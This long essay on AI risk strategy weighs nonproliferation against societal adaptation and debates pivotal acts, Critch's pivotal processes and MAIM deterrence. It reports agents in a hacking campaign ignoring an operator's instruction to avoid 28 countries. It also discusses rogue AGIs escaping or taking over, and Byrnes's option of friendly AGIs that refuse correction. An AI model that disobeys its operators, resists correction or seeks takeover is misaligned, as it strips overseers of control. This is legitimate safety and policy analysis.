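Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, agrees that AI may make very harmful attacks much easier, that some people will attempt them, and that society cannot yet reliably prevent them. She rejects the conclusion that governments should try to restrict access indefinitely. The best models cost more and more to train, but training a model to any fixed level of ability keeps getting cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

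A government that wants to control only the most advanced systems can watch a few very large projects. If it wants to keep anyone from getting AI with a particular ability, such as helping a novice hack the power grid, it has to watch more people each year. Toner imagines a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

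Toner calls the time before a new capability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer", and wants governments and companies to use it to build defences. Operators of power grids and hospitals could rework their security while only the leader has the capability. Health authorities could stockpile protective equipment, expand disease monitoring, and build factories that can quickly switch to a new vaccine. Temporary limits on spread would lengthen the buffer, as would better forecasts, which would let defenders start sooner. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues similarly argue that controlling which systems exist and how they spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and also blocks beneficial uses. They recommend adaptation alongside such controls.

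Pilz and colleagues add that the same progress that gives a small group last year's capability usually gives leading developers a better one, so they can use stronger models to defend against weaker ones. Even if the models are equally good, leading developers can run more copies or run them faster. This advantage shrinks as a capability approaches the point where further improvement makes little practical difference.

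Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that controlling the spread of powerful AI is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. One discovery that made training much cheaper could make it fail, and the damage would be worse if nobody had prepared. They prefer many separate defences across society. They concede that governments have done little to build these, since doing so requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies.

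This neglect is a serious problem for the adaptation strategy, because the buffer helps only if defenders use it. The recent lag in cyber capability has been roughly half a year, and a hospital might not finish buying new equipment in that time before attackers caught up. Toner admits that adaptation may fail if progress is very fast or several threats arrive at once. But her argument allows governments to pursue both delay and defence, since a temporary delay gives defenders more time.

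### Software flaws

Software should suit this strategy well. A defender who finds a flaw first can fix it and copy the fix to every machine with almost no effort. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools have long found flaws on a scale no human could match. These tools were free to everyone but came to be used mainly for defense, partly because defenders had better access to the systems they tested. Early in that shift, though, teenagers brought down major websites.

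AI has made the time between publishing a security fix and installing it more dangerous. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that a cheap open-weight model could turn published fixes for one popular browser into working attacks before users received the update, but the same model failed against another browser. They make no claim about whether AI favours attackers or defenders overall. They recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready and delivering them faster. Madhavapeddy (2026), in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, reports that within minutes of posting a fix for an open-source web library, he saw strangers testing his own server for the flaw.

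Premise 3 got an early test in the autumn of 2026, after an open-weight model reached roughly the hacking ability that had alarmed people in April. A few weeks earlier, Lambert had written that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview's weights had been public from the start. A wave of critical flaws that some called "Black October" followed, and the Wall Street Journal reported that the specialists who respond to cyberattacks were under strain. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks* (2026), Lambert says "fine" may be the wrong word for the expensive changes ahead, but he still sees more of an acceleration than a collapse.

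*The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an article from an investment firm's newsletter, describes a campaign by a single operator using a cheap open-weight model. According to a security company cited in the article, the operator broke into 395 organisations, half of them schools, in 48 countries. The operator's AI agents ignored an instruction to avoid 28 countries, so the operator did not fully control the attack.

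In software, wide access to dangerous AI has caused many incidents, but victims have been able to recover so far. Based on a few months of evidence, premise 3 is therefore weak for software. It would be stronger if attackers could disable power or water in many places at once, or kept breaking in faster than victims could recover. Schools and hospitals are in the most danger because they often lack the staff to install fixes quickly, even when the flaw is easy to repair.

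### Engineered disease

Defence against a new disease is much slower. Unless people are vaccinated in advance, Sotos explains, doctors must detect the outbreak and identify its cause. Researchers then have to develop and test a remedy, and manufacturers may have to produce and deliver billions of doses, all before the disease takes hold. A stronger AI could speed up vaccine design, but clinical trials and manufacturing would still take time. Pilz and colleagues doubt that even a very capable protein model could easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a somewhat weaker one.

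Defenders have a better chance of stopping an attack before anyone releases the disease. Kapoor and Narayanan note that AI may supply information, but an attacker still needs materials, specialised equipment and laboratory skill. Suppliers can screen orders for synthetic DNA. Bostrom suggests going further by having a few closely monitored companies make DNA for everyone, instead of selling the machines that make it. Such physical controls are more like controls on uranium than controls on model weights. They keep the number of people who could carry out an attack well below the number who have a capable AI.

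Such controls only work if nearly all suppliers apply them, because an attacker needs just one supplier that doesn't. If they fail, premise 3 is strong, since a single release could kill millions and nobody can recall a contagious disease. The buffer is therefore better used to prepare measures that work against any disease, such as protective equipment, monitoring and broad antiviral drugs, than to wait to learn which disease to fight.

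### A misaligned superintelligence

A misaligned superintelligence would be as dangerous in the hands of a careful laboratory as in those of a terrorist group if neither could control it, so screening customers or deterring criminals would not lower *p*. Toner says her argument covers misuse but not AI takeover, because people have long experience adapting to powerful tools but none with machines more capable than themselves.

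Toner's distinction between the most advanced systems and a fixed level of ability supports the case for some control. The first superintelligence will probably need one of the largest computing clusters, which few actors can build, so governments could watch those actors for a time. But if algorithms keep improving, superintelligence will eventually become a fixed level of ability that gets cheaper to reach each year, which will make it harder to control, as Toner argues.

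Stronger models held by responsible actors help only if those models are aligned. If no developer has solved alignment, more copies of the leader's system add to the danger. In that case, the number of holders hardly matters, because the first holder may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

Followers matter most if the leader has solved alignment and they have not. Suppose the leader's system has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and four followers' systems have a 50 per cent chance each. If these chances are independent, the total risk is 94.1 per cent, and making the leader's system perfectly safe would lower it only to 93.8 per cent. If the leader's system could contain an unsafe rival nine times out of ten, each follower's chance of causing a catastrophe would fall to 5 per cent and the total risk to 23 per cent. Premise 3 is therefore much stronger if one uncontrolled system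 can defeat all the others than if safe systems can contain it. Nobody knows which is true of superintelligence, and even with containment, a 23 per cent risk would be intolerable.

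## Pivotal acts and the case against acting alone

If one uncontrolled superintelligence can defeat all the others, even a leader who has solved alignment must keep anyone else from building one. Yudkowsky proposes doing this with a pivotal act. Many people use the phrase to mean something weaker than he did, and several researchers who share his fears think it is a mistake to plan such an act at all.

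### What counts as a pivotal act

Yudkowsky defined the term in 2015 on Arbital, a website for explaining difficult ideas. At first it covered any event that would make a large difference, good or bad, "a billion years later", so an AI that wiped out humanity was pivotal too. That made it hard to discuss how difficult pivotal acts are, since destroying the world is probably much easier than saving it. In November 2021 he agreed to a revision, and Arbital's *Pivotal act* now reserves the term for actions that make a large positive difference on that timescale. It calls the harmful counterpart an existential catastrophe.

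Nobody can check a claim about the world in a billion years, so in practice people ask whether an action settles the outcome or drastically improves the odds. Arbital illustrates this with a deck of cards in which the aces are superintelligences. A red ace is a good outcome, a black ace is a bad one, and the dealing continues until an ace appears. A card that changes the remaining aces from 10 per cent red to 90 per cent red is pivotal, even though the game goes on. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 per cent is very welcome but not pivotal. Curing cancer is not pivotal either, because the same laboratories would still be building the same systems afterwards.

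The definition is strict because almost anything affects humanity's survival through some chain of causes, which tempts people to stretch it. For example, someone who wants a grant for AI safety could write about truck drivers losing their jobs to robots, and argue that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries hostile, and hostile countries are more likely to start an AI arms race.

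Raemon (2022), in *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, complains that people now use the term for anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. One commenter under the essay refused to finish the Arbital page because it seemed to treat terms used by perhaps half a dozen people at MIRI as standard in the field. The complaint about tone is fair, but the distinction between pivotal acts and such delays still matters, as the usual examples show.

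### Four examples

Yudkowsky thinks his stock example, "burn all GPUs", slightly overestimates the power a pivotal act would take. He would not choose it in practice, because microscopic machines would have to find every GPU in a complicated and changing world, which would make the AI that designed them needlessly hard to align. It may not meet the definition of a pivotal act, because factories would make new GPUs and governments would treat the developer as an enemy. To make the result last, the developer would also have to prevent rebuilding, by either overpowering the world's governments or persuading them. If that is right, the example underestimates the power required.

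Arbital's own example is uploading, which means scanning people's brains and running them as software. A limited AI builds the scanner, and fifty uploaded researchers then work on alignment at 10,000 times normal speed, so each could do a century of thinking in under four days. They might still fail, but they would no longer be racing the rest of the world, which is why Arbital counts the upload as pivotal. However, only their thinking would be faster, so if they needed experiments on large AI models, they would still have to wait for the results. A developer able to run human minds this fast might already be able to run something smarter and more dangerous.

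A ten-year delay is pivotal only if someone has a plan for using the ten years. Without one, the world faces the same danger a decade later, with better algorithms and more chips. One commenter on Raemon's essay writes that a six-year delay is enough if a second plan will succeed provided humanity survives six years after AGI. Another commenter's default plan is to delay AGI by ten years and solve alignment in that time, which should be easier once researchers know what AGI looks like. That plan works if making an AI safe takes eight years and there would otherwise be only one, but not if it takes thirty. Since nobody has a good estimate, an act that can maintain the delay for as long as necessary is much more valuable than one that lasts a fixed period. Raemon reports that people who used the looser meaning of "pivotal act" seemed surprised to hear that they also needed a plan for using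 the time.

A treaty is harder to classify. Arbital lists a unified world government with powerful monitoring of dangerous technologies as a borderline case, and a treaty between sovereign states is weaker because its members can cheat or leave. As with the ten-year delay, a treaty would change the outcome if it lasted until researchers solved alignment, but five years probably wouldn't be long enough. A treaty also isn't an act by a single developer, which most critics of pivotal acts consider an advantage.

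### Whether a weak AI could do it

Yudkowsky claims that there is no "pivotal weak act", a pivotal act that an AI could perform while being too weak to do serious harm. His main reason is that if a weak AI were enough to stop the leader's rivals, people could already stop them without it.

He adds that abilities generalise. Any method of driving red cars also works for blue ones, and a system that can design machines to destroy every GPU can design machines for other purposes. Its safety must then come from its goals rather than its limitations. He compares such a system to a reactor core that melts down unless its designers build in the right properties and maintain them.

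The developer also cannot rehearse the act. An AI can practise a game or a programming task millions of times, but other people would notice the first failed attempt to destroy the world's GPUs. Yudkowsky thinks people could not check the plan beforehand either. He argues that if they can foresee all the effects of what an AI proposes, the AI is weaker than they are in that field.

This last step is the most doubtful. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who pioneered the training of AI on human feedback, answered Yudkowsky's list in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (June 2022). He objects that in virtually every field, checking an idea is much easier than coming up with it. A commenter under *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* defends Yudkowsky on the narrower ground that people might be able to understand a design for GPU-destroying machines in principle, but could need months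 or years to be sure that the machines would attack only GPUs and not, say, the AI's own off-switch. The two views are compatible, because checking may be far easier than inventing and still take longer than the leader has.

Political support also changes how powerful the AI must be. A commenter under another copy of an essay by Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, describes a trade-off in which having less technical ability means needing more political ability, and vice versa. The extremes are someone who could build an aligned superintelligence in a basement without allies and someone who already ruled the world and so had no need for one. Any realistic plan falls in between. An AI that helps inspectors find hidden data centres would be far too weak to stop anyone by itself, but could be very useful to governments that had already agreed to a ban. Yudkowsky could reply that the ban,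 rather than the AI, would then be stopping people. That seems correct, and it means his claim is strongest for a developer without political support.

Critch accepts the claim but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that if any single actor strong enough to stop everyone else is dangerous because of that strength, nobody should try to achieve the whole result through one.

### Many small contributions

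Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that powerful AI may well take over irreversibly and that humanity may respond badly. But he considers the idea of a pivotal act misguided, because aligned AI systems can reduce the danger in several ways, none of which has to be decisive. They can speed up alignment research, help to demonstrate convincingly how dangerous unaligned systems are, and use up what he calls "free energy", the unexploited opportunities that an unaligned AI could otherwise use to grow explosively. Plausible examples are insecure computers and profitable work that nobody has automated.

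Small contributions can add up to a large one. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 30 per cent, and each of five measures removes a third of whatever risk remains. Together they reduce it to about 4 per cent, although the last removes only two percentage points. The calculation assumes the measures do not all fail for the same reason, but a superintelligence that could get past one might get past all five.

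Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, explains why good systems might fail to contain bad ones. Attack may be easier than defence, the defenders may lack resources, and people may not trust even a well-behaved AI enough to let it do what is needed. An uncontrolled AI could enter a nuclear weapons system or release self-copying machines across a border without permission, while the owners of an aligned AI would forbid both, even if a defence depended on them. Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would be enough. He considers extreme measures that may be the only ones that would work, such as forcibly preventing all AGI or relying on friendly AGIs that do not let people correct them.

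Whether a pivotal act is needed depends largely on how fast AI improves. If AI takes years to go from somewhat useful to overwhelmingly powerful, each generation of aligned systems has time to strengthen the world's defences against the next. Gradual measures have little time to work if the change takes weeks, so one decisive step looks more necessary. Christiano has become less confident that progress will be slow, which he defines as the world economy doubling over four years before it first doubles in one. According to a commenter under *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, he recently gave this a 40 per cent chance.

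Christiano's second objection is that a developer strong enough to restrict computers everywhere could also dictate a new world order, and existing states would be right to see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard it would be to take over the world in secret and how strongly governments would respond. He grants that persuading governments to restrict AI would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he thinks it is much more likely than Yudkowsky's own estimate of humanity's chances. That is a good argument against dismissing diplomacy as hopeless, because someone who gives the pivotal act a 1 per cent chance of working cannot reject a treaty for having only a 5 per cent chance.

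### Heroic steps and layers of defence

Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, would prefer to drop the term "pivotal act". "Heroic changes are mostly not the way you improve safety of complex systems," he wrote in a comment on Raemon's essay. Engineers make a nuclear power plant safe by adding many layers of protection, so that one failure does not lead to another. Kulveit concedes that a SWAT team could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room and shutting down the reactor, but says most safety does not come from interventions like that.

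He also suspects that pivotal acts replace a messy problem with a tidy one that is harder to solve. He challenges readers to name any pivotal acts in the past three billion years. He would rather look for forces that push in a good direction over time, such as profit, culture or useful theory. For example, developers may find that alignment methods help them build better products. He doesn't claim that this incentive would be strong enough by itself.

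Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI with Yudkowsky, replied that such general rules about complex systems leave out the details of this one. If AGI is an exception, the rule won't show it, and "you just die if you over-rely on the heuristic." He saw no smooth process leading from the present to a good future unless somebody deliberately takes major steps. Because AGI is new, he added, the lack of earlier pivotal acts is little evidence about whether one is needed now. Kulveit complained that Bensinger had treated "mostly" as "never".

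The power plant is a good comparison for safety within one project, but less good for the problem of followers, because protections at one plant don't make a neighbour's unprotected plant safe. Still, countries made nuclear power safer through regulators, inspections and shared standards, all of which fit Kulveit's picture, and not by having one operator destroy everyone else's reactors. Reactor accidents have been survivable, though, and people could learn from them. Bensinger's reply is most convincing if nobody would survive the first serious AI accident.

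Neither ruled out the other's approach. In another exchange, Kulveit guessed that a deliberately planned pivotal act had a 2 to 5 per cent chance of being the solution. Bensinger gave the same odds that, if anything saves the future, it will be a gradual process involving many institutions.

### The harm done by planning to act alone

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, Critch (2022) objects separately that intending to carry out a pivotal act does harm long before anyone acts on it. He says he has met at least a dozen people who seriously wanted the first AGI developer to shut down all the others by force. Others joked about it in a way that left him unsure whether they meant it. He didn't find the idea at OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic, the leading companies of the time.

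A laboratory that adopts such a plan must hire people willing to violate other companies' property and other countries' borders. They will find it hard to cooperate in good faith with outsiders, and as the laboratory grows, they will start to distrust new colleagues who have doubts. If the laboratory builds something powerful, its staff will feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors can shut them down or defend themselves. Executives also have to worry that employees prepared to break the rules for the greater good may turn on their own company.

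The plan will not stay secret, because employees change jobs. Once rivals learn of it, they have reason to fear for their equipment and even their lives, since an attack on a data centre could go wrong and kill people. They also have a new reason to reach AGI first, because the winner may impose its own ideas about safety on everyone. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, this means higher enmity between the teams, which makes them take more risks.

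Critch accepts the first two steps of the usual argument for a pivotal act: AGI could cause human extinction, and if the world lets every project continue, one of them will probably cause it. He denies that the first developer must therefore itself use force. Before it has AGI, it will probably have other surprising systems, which it can show to influential outsiders who doubted that such things were possible. Those outsiders can then help regulate the technology. He wants humanity to have some emergency means of disabling the hardware that an out-of-control AI runs on, but he does not want AI companies to plan it.

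Critics replied that governments often fail to act on such demonstrations. Some biologists make viruses more dangerous to study them, which is known as gain-of-function research. By 2022 there had been alarming results and many proposed rules, but no worldwide ban. Banning this research should also be easier than banning AGI, because everyone understands what a plague is and far less money is at stake. Yudkowsky challenged Critch to get gain-of-function research banned first. About a year later, one of the essay's critics admitted in a review that the world had moved "marginally closer" to governments stopping work on AI capabilities, but said no ban was in sight.

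The same critics said Critch had listed the drawbacks of planning to act alone without comparing the two plans' chances of success. One thought a single developer was several orders of magnitude more likely to succeed than the world's governments, even allowing for how rivals would react. Critch answered that people who look only at the act keep forgetting the effects of intending to carry it out, which begin before the act itself.

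A calculation shows why the two sides fail to persuade each other. Suppose a laboratory's pivotal act has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding, and success removes the danger completely. If the chance of catastrophe is otherwise 50 per cent, the plan lowers it by 2.5 percentage points on average, before counting the fear it causes. The plan does more harm than good if that fear raises the danger by more than about 2.6 points in the cases where the plan fails, which seems entirely possible. If the chance of catastrophe is otherwise 95 per cent, the plan lowers it by 4.75 points, and fear can add at most 5 points in the cases where the plan fails, so at worst the plan breaks even. Critch's objection therefore gives little reason for concern to someone who is nearly certain of catastrophe, but it matters a great deal to anyone who thinks humanity has a reasonable chance that a frightened race could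 reduce.

One possible compromise is that nobody founds a laboratory in order to carry out a pivotal act, but a responsible developer that unexpectedly becomes able to carry one out is allowed to do so. This would avoid some of the fear, because no one would recruit for the purpose, but not all of it, because every rival would know about the exception. The developer would also have to judge, under time pressure, whether its own AI was safe enough, and the teams most confident of that may be the ones that have looked least carefully.

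### A pivotal outcome reached by many institutions

Critch wants humanity to change course through a process rather than a single act. His example in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) is an "AI immune system", which combines a much more secure internet with devices that physically shut down equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one company imposed it on the world, but he would call it a pivotal process if many states and companies each designed and installed a part of it within their own jurisdictions. He does not predict that such a process will succeed, but he thinks it would be safer than a pivotal act, because the world would change piece by piece, and easier, because nobody would be alarmed by a small group trying to transform everything at once.

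Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the proposal sounded gentler only because it left out the details. "It's easy for things to sound less scary when they're vague," he wrote. Someone would have to monitor every computer in the world, he argued, and he asked what would happen to a country that refused. He had talked about burning GPUs because he wanted to be frank about how frightening such plans are.

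Commenters who tried to work out the details found that detecting a rogue AI was itself a problem. An imprecise detector will shut down harmless computers if it acts quickly, and can miss a rogue AI if it acts cautiously. A precise detector will fall behind new kinds of AI unless its makers keep updating it, but the updates give an intruder a way in. Nobody in the discussion could say what evidence of a rogue AI would look like. A false alarm about a computer in another country could also start an international crisis.

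Bensinger's reply was more sympathetic. He wanted people to look for less destructive options than burning GPUs, and was willing to choose a process if it turned out to be the best option. He objected to ruling out single acts in advance. A plan with many steps and participants can make it hard to notice that no step solves the problem, and a committee may slow a good project until it no longer matters.

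He also pointed out that "safer" can mean either that a project is less likely to cause harm itself or that harm is less likely overall. In early 2020, American regulators held back Covid tests. This lowered the risk that a faulty test would hurt someone, but the lack of testing did far more harm. Similarly, extra precautions may keep an AI project from causing a catastrophe but delay it long enough for a less careful rival to catch up and cause one. The point is sound, though a project that rushes can also cause the catastrophe itself.

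The treaty Yudkowsky now supports brings him much closer to Critch on who should act, since it would be a pivotal outcome that many governments reach together. It would still need monitoring and, eventually, force against states that refuse, so the questions he put to Critch apply to it too. They still disagree about pace, because Critch hopes to build safety piece by piece, while Yudkowsky wants a ban that works everywhere.

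### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Governments might not leave the choice to developers. In 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a theory of deterrence they called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither nuclear superpower will attack because the other could still destroy it in return.

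If one state's AI project is close to superintelligence, its rivals have a strong reason to disable it before it is finished. The project's owner may be able to dominate them if it stays under control, and they may die along with everyone else if it doesn't. They could probably disable it, because large AI projects are hard to hide and hard to protect. If every state knows this, none can expect a bid for dominance to succeed. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought this already described relations between the major powers. They wanted governments to strengthen the deterrent, keep advanced chips away from malicious actors and make more chips at home.

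A rival would see a pivotal act as a bid for dominance. The developer may intend only to stop dangerous AI projects, but Christiano pointed out that the same power could be used for anything. No foreign government could verify that the developer would use it only for that purpose.

An open attempt would give rivals plenty of time to prepare and a reason to intervene early. It would also alert the developer's own government, which might take over the project before any foreign state acted. In a secret attempt, the developer would have to hide a very large computing cluster and the intentions of hundreds of employees. If rivals discovered the project late, they would have little time to find out what it was for, and the secrecy would look like proof of hostile intent. Either way, the threat of sabotage gives the developer a reason to act before its safety work is complete. Sabotage that set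 the developer back by a year could also wipe out its lead and put a less careful project in front.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is weak in several respects. A missile launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves gradually, in the same data centres that serve customers, and the most advanced models may remain unreleased for months. An outside state would struggle to tell a bid for dominance from a commercial product. It might wait too long to act, or start a war by attacking a nuclear power's harmless project.

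MAIM also differs from nuclear deterrence in that it requires a state to strike first, on uncertain evidence, against a country that has not attacked it. Leaders who doubt that superintelligence is possible, or that it would be decisive, will not take that risk, and a rival who knows of their doubts will not be deterred. States that take the threat of a strike seriously can respond by protecting, dispersing and hiding their projects, which makes the next attempt to build superintelligence harder to detect. The powers may not be equally vulnerable either, and the better-protected one has less to fear from trying.

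Even successful sabotage only delays a project. The researchers keep what they have learned, and as algorithms improve they need less hardware to try again. States would have to keep monitoring and disrupting a growing number of projects, including small ones that no government controls. Like the ten-year delay, MAIM is therefore useful if the powers spend the time solving alignment or negotiating an agreement they can verify, but by itself it leaves them facing the same danger later.

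## Whether a pivotal act fits inside the lead

A leader that decides on a pivotal act must finish it before a careless follower builds a dangerous system. According to Premise 5, the leader can't, because making the AI safe enough takes longer than the lead lasts.

### The condition

As before, T is the time needed to make an AI safe enough for the act, and W is the window. Let A be the time the act itself takes, and D any delay that security, regulation or an agreement adds to the window. The act fits if

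T + A < W + D

Nobody knows T or A, so the table uses an assumed three months for the act and three possible windows. Four months is close to recent estimates of the lag for open models, eight months is near the upper end of the measured lags, and two years is Yudkowsky's higher guess.

| Window | Left for safety work | Delay needed if T is 6 months | Delay needed if T is 1 year | Delay needed if T is 3 years |
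|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 month | 5 months | 11 months | 35 months |
| 8 months | 5 months | 1 month | 7 months | 31 months |
| 2 years | 21 months | none | none | 15 months |

If others remain as far behind the leader as they are today, and nothing delays them further, the leader succeeds only if it has almost finished its safety work when the dangerous capability arrives. A modest delay helps a leader that needs another six months or a year for that work, but one that needs three years would have to hold everyone else back for most of that time.

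The leader may also be late to notice that the window has opened. Pilz and colleagues warn that developers who do not test rigorously may miss a dangerous capability until many people have access to it. Even careful testers can disagree about when a model has crossed a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If the window lasts four months and the act takes three, a leader that notices two months late does not have enough time to finish.

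### How falling costs affect leaders and followers

Pilz and colleagues explain why other developers eventually gain the leader's current capabilities even if nobody steals or publishes anything. In their model, a developer's money buys operations on chips, and training turns those operations into performance. Both steps become more efficient over time. The computing power a dollar buys from AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Better algorithms halved the compute needed to train an image classifier to a fixed accuracy every nine months between 2012 and 2022.

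The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more actors can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model, so everyone who keeps spending improves, including the leader. Suppose that at first only a company with a billion dollars to spend can build a dangerous capability. Later a company with a hundred million can build it, and eventually an individual can. By then the first company has a far stronger model, and may have found another dangerous capability that nobody else can reach yet.

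Leaders have also raised their budgets faster than others. GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. Pilz and colleagues expect rising budgets to extend the leaders' advantage at least in the near future, though spending cannot keep growing exponentially for long. Even while spending grows that fast, it doesn't prevent followers from reaching any given capability.

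A leader preparing a pivotal act benefits from the performance effect only while it keeps building stronger models. If it stops to make its current system safe, other developers keep gaining capabilities through the access effect. Pilz and colleagues accept that the gap could narrow for this reason. They add that if the leader finds a model uncontrollable and refuses to deploy it, others will still become able to build a similar model.

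### A formula for the lag

One can turn this model into a rough estimate of the lag. Suppose the leader has just trained a dangerous model and a follower has *R* times less compute. Each year the follower's training compute grows by a factor *b*, and algorithmic progress makes each operation *g* times as useful. After *t* years, the follower's effective compute, meaning its compute adjusted for better methods, has grown by a factor of (*g* × *b*)^*t*. It reaches the leader's original level when this equals *R*, so

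lag = ln *R* / ln(*g* × *b*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The compute gap between the leading companies and many Chinese and open-model developers is about tenfold, according to Epoch AI, so *R* = 10. If *g* = 3 and *b* = 4, effective compute grows twelvefold a year and the lag is 2.30/2.48 of a year, or about 11 months. If distillation cuts the compute the follower needs by a factor of three, *R* falls to 3.3 and the lag to about six months.

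These rates are illustrative. *b* matches a finding that Pilz and colleagues cite, that compute for the largest training runs had doubled about every six months since 2010. Their figure for image classifiers would make *g* about 2.5, which gives a lag of one year instead of 11 months. But these data end in about 2022, and progress has sped up since. The formula also leaves out the months a follower needs for training. For a rival with as much compute as the leader, it gives a lag of zero, and the window is also close to zero if that rival is careless.

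The formula is more useful for comparing policies than for predicting dates.

| Case | *R* | *g* | *b* | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new limits | 10 | 3 | 4 | 11 months |
| No new limits, with distillation | 3.3 | 3 | 4 | 6 months |
| Spending frozen, chips still improve | 10 | 3 | 1.4 | 19 months |
| Compute frozen | 10 | 3 | 1 | 2.1 years |
| Compute frozen, with distillation | 3.3 | 3 | 1 | 13 months |
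| Compute frozen, slower algorithmic progress | 10 | 1.5 | 1 | 5.7 years |
| Compute and algorithms frozen | 10 | 1 | 1 | never closes |

Freezing everyone's compute roughly doubles the lag, but the gap still closes in about two years because algorithms keep improving. It stays open only if algorithmic progress stops too. Freezing only spending does less, since the same money buys more computing power each year. A compute freeze would probably also slow algorithmic progress, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Nobody knows by how much, and lowering *g* from 3 to 1.5 lengthens the lag by more than three years.

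The limits must apply to the followers. Once the leader has a dangerous capability, when a follower gets it depends on the follower's own growth, so the leader can then stop training without shortening its window. But if the leader pauses for three months just before reaching the capability, an 11-month window shrinks to eight.

Keeping each improvement in methods secret for six months delays followers by less than six months if they can make up part of the difference with more compute. At *g* = 3 and *b* = 4, the secrecy adds less than three months to the lag. If compute is frozen, the lag grows by the full six months. Secrecy and limits on compute therefore work much better together.

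The formula gives much longer lags for small groups. A group with 10,000 times less compute than the leader would trail by more than six years if its compute budget grew only as chips improved. This lag applies only if the group has to train the model itself. If a developer releases the weights, the group can use the model without waiting.

### When AI speeds up the research

The formula assumes steady progress, but AI now does part of the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence of how much this affects the pace. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on its released and unreleased models and interviewed about fifteen of its employees. They estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October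 2025.

The size of the speed-up is uncertain. METR's main calculation, which uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, puts it at 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Other analyses of the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9 (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models.

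METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Reasoning models are a plausible cause, since Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* linked them to an acceleration in three of the four capability measures it examined.

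Outsiders can't check the most important evidence. Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too. Mowshowitz adds that someone looking only at public models could mistake the acceleration for a single jump with Mythos Preview followed by progress at the old rate, which Anthropic's internal models rule out.

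If the pace of progress doubles, an eight-month lead contains as much progress as sixteen months did before. The length of the lead also depends on who else speeds up. If Anthropic's pace doubles and a follower's does not, each year adds a year to the time the follower needs to catch up, so an 11-month lag becomes 23 months after a year. If both double their pace, the leader is ahead by the same amount of progress but has half as long to use it, because the follower closes the same tenfold compute gap in less than six months.

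The evidence does not show which is happening. In April 2026 Epoch AI expected leading companies to eventually pull further ahead by running more of the best AIs on their own research. METR's lower figure for all developers together fits that prediction, but Bot Mutiny gives two other explanations that METR considered. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

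If everyone's research speeds up, a pivotal act becomes harder to fit inside the window, because the act itself may not get faster. Suppose the window is 11 months, safety work takes seven and the act takes three, which leaves a month to spare. If all research doubles in speed, the window shrinks to about five and a half months. The act may still take three, because it requires building equipment or persuading governments, and that leaves two and a half for safety work. Safety work would have to become almost three times as fast to fit, compared with twice as fast for capability research.

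### Whether alignment research speeds up as much

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must be helping researchers if the overall pace of progress has doubled. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Progress comes from larger training runs as well as better methods, so methods must improve two to three times as fast as before to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments grows no faster than before, the effective amount of work must rise by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Easy ideas also run out sooner, which brings Cotra's estimate to about tenfold. Cotra calls the number very uncertain, though Anthropic's staff informally report a similar gain of about twelvefold.

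On this reasoning, alignment could speed up more than capability research, because some alignment work, such as theory or finding flaws in a safety plan, might depend mostly on thought and little on large experiments. In a model like Cotra's, a tenfold increase in work makes research about three times as fast when work and compute matter equally, but about six times as fast when work counts for four fifths of the total.

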